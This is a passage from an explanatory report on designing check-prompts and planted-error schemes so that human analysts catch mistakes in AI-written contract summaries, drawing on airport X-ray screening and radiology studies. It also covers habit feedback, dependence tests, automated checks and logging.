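If a prompt appears on every fifth summary, the analyst may learn to read those carefully and skim the rest. Choosing the summaries at random prevents this. It also lets the company fairly compare summaries with and without a prompt.

The case for random timing rests mainly on that reasoning. The security-warning experiments varied how often warnings appeared and what they looked like, but didn't compare a random schedule with a regular one. The designer should randomise only which summaries get a prompt, and keep the prompt at the same point within each summary.

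Breaks from the prompt have better support. In the app experiment, the odds that students rejected a risky app were about twice as high when they had gone a day or more without a warning. This evidence is borderline because the paper used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A company could test the idea by turning the prompt off on random days, but it would have to count the errors people missed on those days.

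Breaks from the work may also help. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners under a high workload. Their detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster and faster. According to the newsletter, breaks generally improve performance in tasks that demand attention. If the analyst is tired, a ten-minute break will probably help her more than a redesigned prompt.

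### Planted errors with feedback

Airports have long used a version of seeded errors. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears if the screener misses the planted item, and others that appear when the screener finds it or reports a threat in a bag where the machine planted nothing.

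*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) gives three reasons for doing this: it makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and lets the airport monitor how well they detect threats. All three would also apply to the analyst.

Planted errors seem to make people report more targets, but may not make them better at telling targets from everything else. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. It also raised false alarms, which suggests that people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

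*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over screening each image twice. Riz à Porta and colleagues state that inserted images improve threat detection at airports, but they rely on earlier work and did not test this themselves.

For the contract company, a lower threshold could still be worthwhile, but it should count the extra false alarms.

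Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that screeners rated 34% of X-ray images with planted threats as having a visible artifact or showing an unlikely scenario. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of bombs.

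The 2025 study tested whether the flaws mattered, using 600 of these images and 83 professional screeners. Threats at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects weren't. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the miss rate for planted items at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the angles made screeners look slightly better than they were.

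The surrounding text can also reveal a planted error. If somebody changes "90 days" to "30 days" in one sentence of a summary but forgets to change it in the next, the analyst can catch the error without opening the contract. Reusing the AI's real errors should make such inconsistencies less likely.

The feedback should show her the evidence: "We planted an error in this summary. Clause 14 gives 90 days." This corrects her impression that checking never finds anything, but it may also make the AI seem worse than it is. Adding 8 wrong summaries to the batch of 200 would raise the share of wrong summaries from 4% to 7.7%. The company could tell her roughly how many errors it plants and how many real ones its audits find.

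Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment improved after a single round of feedback, which is encouraging. But no long trial has shown that feedback on planted errors keeps people checking AI outputs carefully.

### Feedback on the user's own habits

A tool can describe how someone has been working instead of repeating a request to check. The analyst might see the message "You accepted your last 40 summaries and opened two contracts." This message changes with her behaviour and gives her information she may not have.

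*Designing Against Deskilling*, from September 2026, tested feedback of this kind on how people use AI. Its participants practised ten problems with fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most of them could ask a language model for advice, for part of the solution or for the complete answer. After each problem, some got a short message with three parts:

- how they had used the assistant
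- what that meant for their practice
- something to notice about their own understanding in the next problems.

The message didn't tell them how much help to ask for.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with a points reward for asking for less help | 15% | 58% |
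| AI with feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

People who got feedback asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test than those who didn't. The reward had no significant effect on either result. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for complete answers on consecutive problems. After asking for one, people asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

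Both effects of the feedback are uncertain. The tests were one-sided, as planned in advance. The usual 95% interval just reaches "no effect" for the change in requests and includes it for test scores. People who got only the feedback scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss but didn't clearly teach them more.

The experiment provides little evidence about catching AI errors, because the researchers designed the assistant to give correct answers. The feedback changed how people used the AI, but it didn't make them significantly better at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Because everything happened in one session, the experiment also can't show whether people would still read the message after a month.

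More than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in places they never looked at. Yet *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people where they had looked did not help them search better. A message telling an analyst that she has opened only two of 40 contracts may fail in the same way unless it also helps her decide which ones to open.

A weekly message is probably safer than one after every summary, since feedback can become as repetitive as any other prompt. It should mention missed errors as well as unopened contracts. Otherwise the analyst could improve her figures by opening every contract without reading it.

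### Do prompts build a habit or replace one?

A prompt may teach people to check AI outputs on their own, or it may teach them to check only when prompted. People would do well in either case while the prompt was on the screen, so a trial can distinguish the two effects only by removing the prompt and seeing whether people still check.

*Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, July 2026) reports some evidence that people remember an AI's questions. In a 14-day study, 29 actors kept journals about the characters they were playing. For part of that time, a tool asked them three questions a day about the character but would not write anything for them. After they stopped using the tool, the actors rated how much they recalled its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions. The average rating was 4.87 on a seven-point scale.

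Kang's interpretation of this as a lasting habit seems too strong, because the rating is self-reported and less than one point above the middle of the scale. The actors also wanted to think about their characters, while an analyst near the end of the workday mostly wants to leave. Kang also proposes judging such tools by how well people do the task after the tool is gone, which is more useful than the rating.

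de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, sets out the opposite worry. If professionals reflect only when a tool asks them to, the prompts may replace the habit of monitoring their own work. Taking the tool away would then leave them with neither the prompts nor the habit. De Jong argues that experiments with a single session can't settle the matter, because they measure accuracy and reliance immediately after people see the prompt. Even longer studies of trust in AI have mostly asked whether people rely on it appropriately, and not whether they can still reason well without it.

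The paper presents no new data, but its argument applies to nearly all the evidence on interrupting prompts. De Jong also co-wrote the 2025 study of partial explanations, so the criticism comes from someone who has tested such designs. The paper also raises two practical problems. Experienced professionals may resent prompts that imply they can't think for themselves, and a company that measures speed may switch to a competing tool that doesn't slow people down.

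A company can test whether its analysts have come to depend on a prompt. After two months of use, it could turn the prompt off for a random half of them and compare both halves with a group that never had it. The detection rates below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Never had the prompt | Still has it | Prompt turned off | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 38% | People have learned to check unprompted |
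| 20% | 40% | 20% | The prompt works only while people see it |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | People have come to depend on it |
| 20% | 21% | 20% | The prompt no longer does much |

The second result is no reason to drop the prompt, which can be useful without teaching the analysts to check outputs unprompted. The third is a reason for care, because a software update that disabled the prompt would leave the analysts worse at checking than if they had never had it. The company should also test the analysts again some weeks later, because a new habit may fade.

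### When an automated check should replace the prompt

If a program can find an error reliably, the tool shouldn't ask a person to look for it. Comparing a number in a summary with the number in a clause is probably a task that suits a program. Suppose five of the eight wrong summaries have a wrong notice period, and a program detects 90% of those. The analyst confirms each one and still catches 20% of the other three errors, so together they catch 5.1 of the eight. If she checked less carefully because of the program and caught only 10% of the others, the total would be 4.8. Both totals are well above the 3.04 from the best use of prompts, but the program's 90% is also an assumption that the company would have to test.

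Automation makes the most sense when errors are rare, because prompting people takes about the same amount of time but catches fewer errors. If 200 summaries contain eight errors, prompting people to check the riskiest 40 takes about nine minutes per additional error caught. If they contain only two, it takes about 37 minutes. Hallsworth mentions a paper with the related finding that paying people to supervise AI becomes more expensive as the AI gets more accurate.

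Prompts can also tire people. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI, in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people who supervise a lot of AI work may have more demanding jobs. But Hallsworth's conclusion that more human oversight isn't always better fits the frequency example, where prompting people to check every output wasted most of the prompts.

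A prompt is still the better choice when the check requires judgement, such as deciding whether an amendment replaces an old clause. A person should also stay involved if the automated check is likely to make the same mistakes as the AI. For example, the same language model may misread the clause again when asked to check it. Prompts and automated checks can also be combined, with the program checking every number and prompting the analyst only when it can't find a clause or finds two that conflict. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code when it replaced most permission requests with an automated check.

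### What to log, and when to revise or withdraw a prompt

For every summary, the company should log whether a prompt appeared, which version it was and why it appeared. It should also log whether the analyst opened the clause before deciding, what she answered, how long she took and whether she accepted the summary. The company also needs to know whether the summary was wrong, which requires planting errors or auditing summaries later.

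The log has to include summaries without a prompt, or the company won't notice if people have stopped checking them. It also helps to leave out the prompt on a random tenth of the summaries that would normally get one, so the company can keep comparing how people check equally risky summaries with and without a prompt.

| What the log shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| People dismiss the prompt without opening the clause | Show it less often, or open the clause automatically |
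| People open the clause but still miss the error | Change the question, or check that the tool opens the right clause |
| Prompted summaries are wrong no more often than others | Improve the risk ranking |
| People miss more errors in unprompted summaries than before the prompt existed | Add random prompts; withdraw the prompt if the total caught is still lower |
| Most errors are ones a program could find | Replace the prompt with an automated check |
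| Each additional error caught costs more than it saves | Withdraw the prompt |

These decisions take longer than a manager might expect. If a prompt raises the share of planted errors that analysts catch from 20% to 50%, confirming the difference takes about 36 planted errors with the prompt and 36 without it, and somewhat more because results from the same analyst are related. Ten analysts who each see one planted error a week would need at least eight weeks. If the prompt has weakened and raises the share only from 20% to 30%, they would need more than a year.

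The company should therefore decide in advance how much an additional caught error is worth and when it will review the results. It can act sooner on clear signs, such as analysts dismissing 95% of prompts within two seconds. When it withdraws a prompt, it should remove it for a random half of the analysts first and keep planting errors for both halves, to see whether people have come to depend on the prompt.
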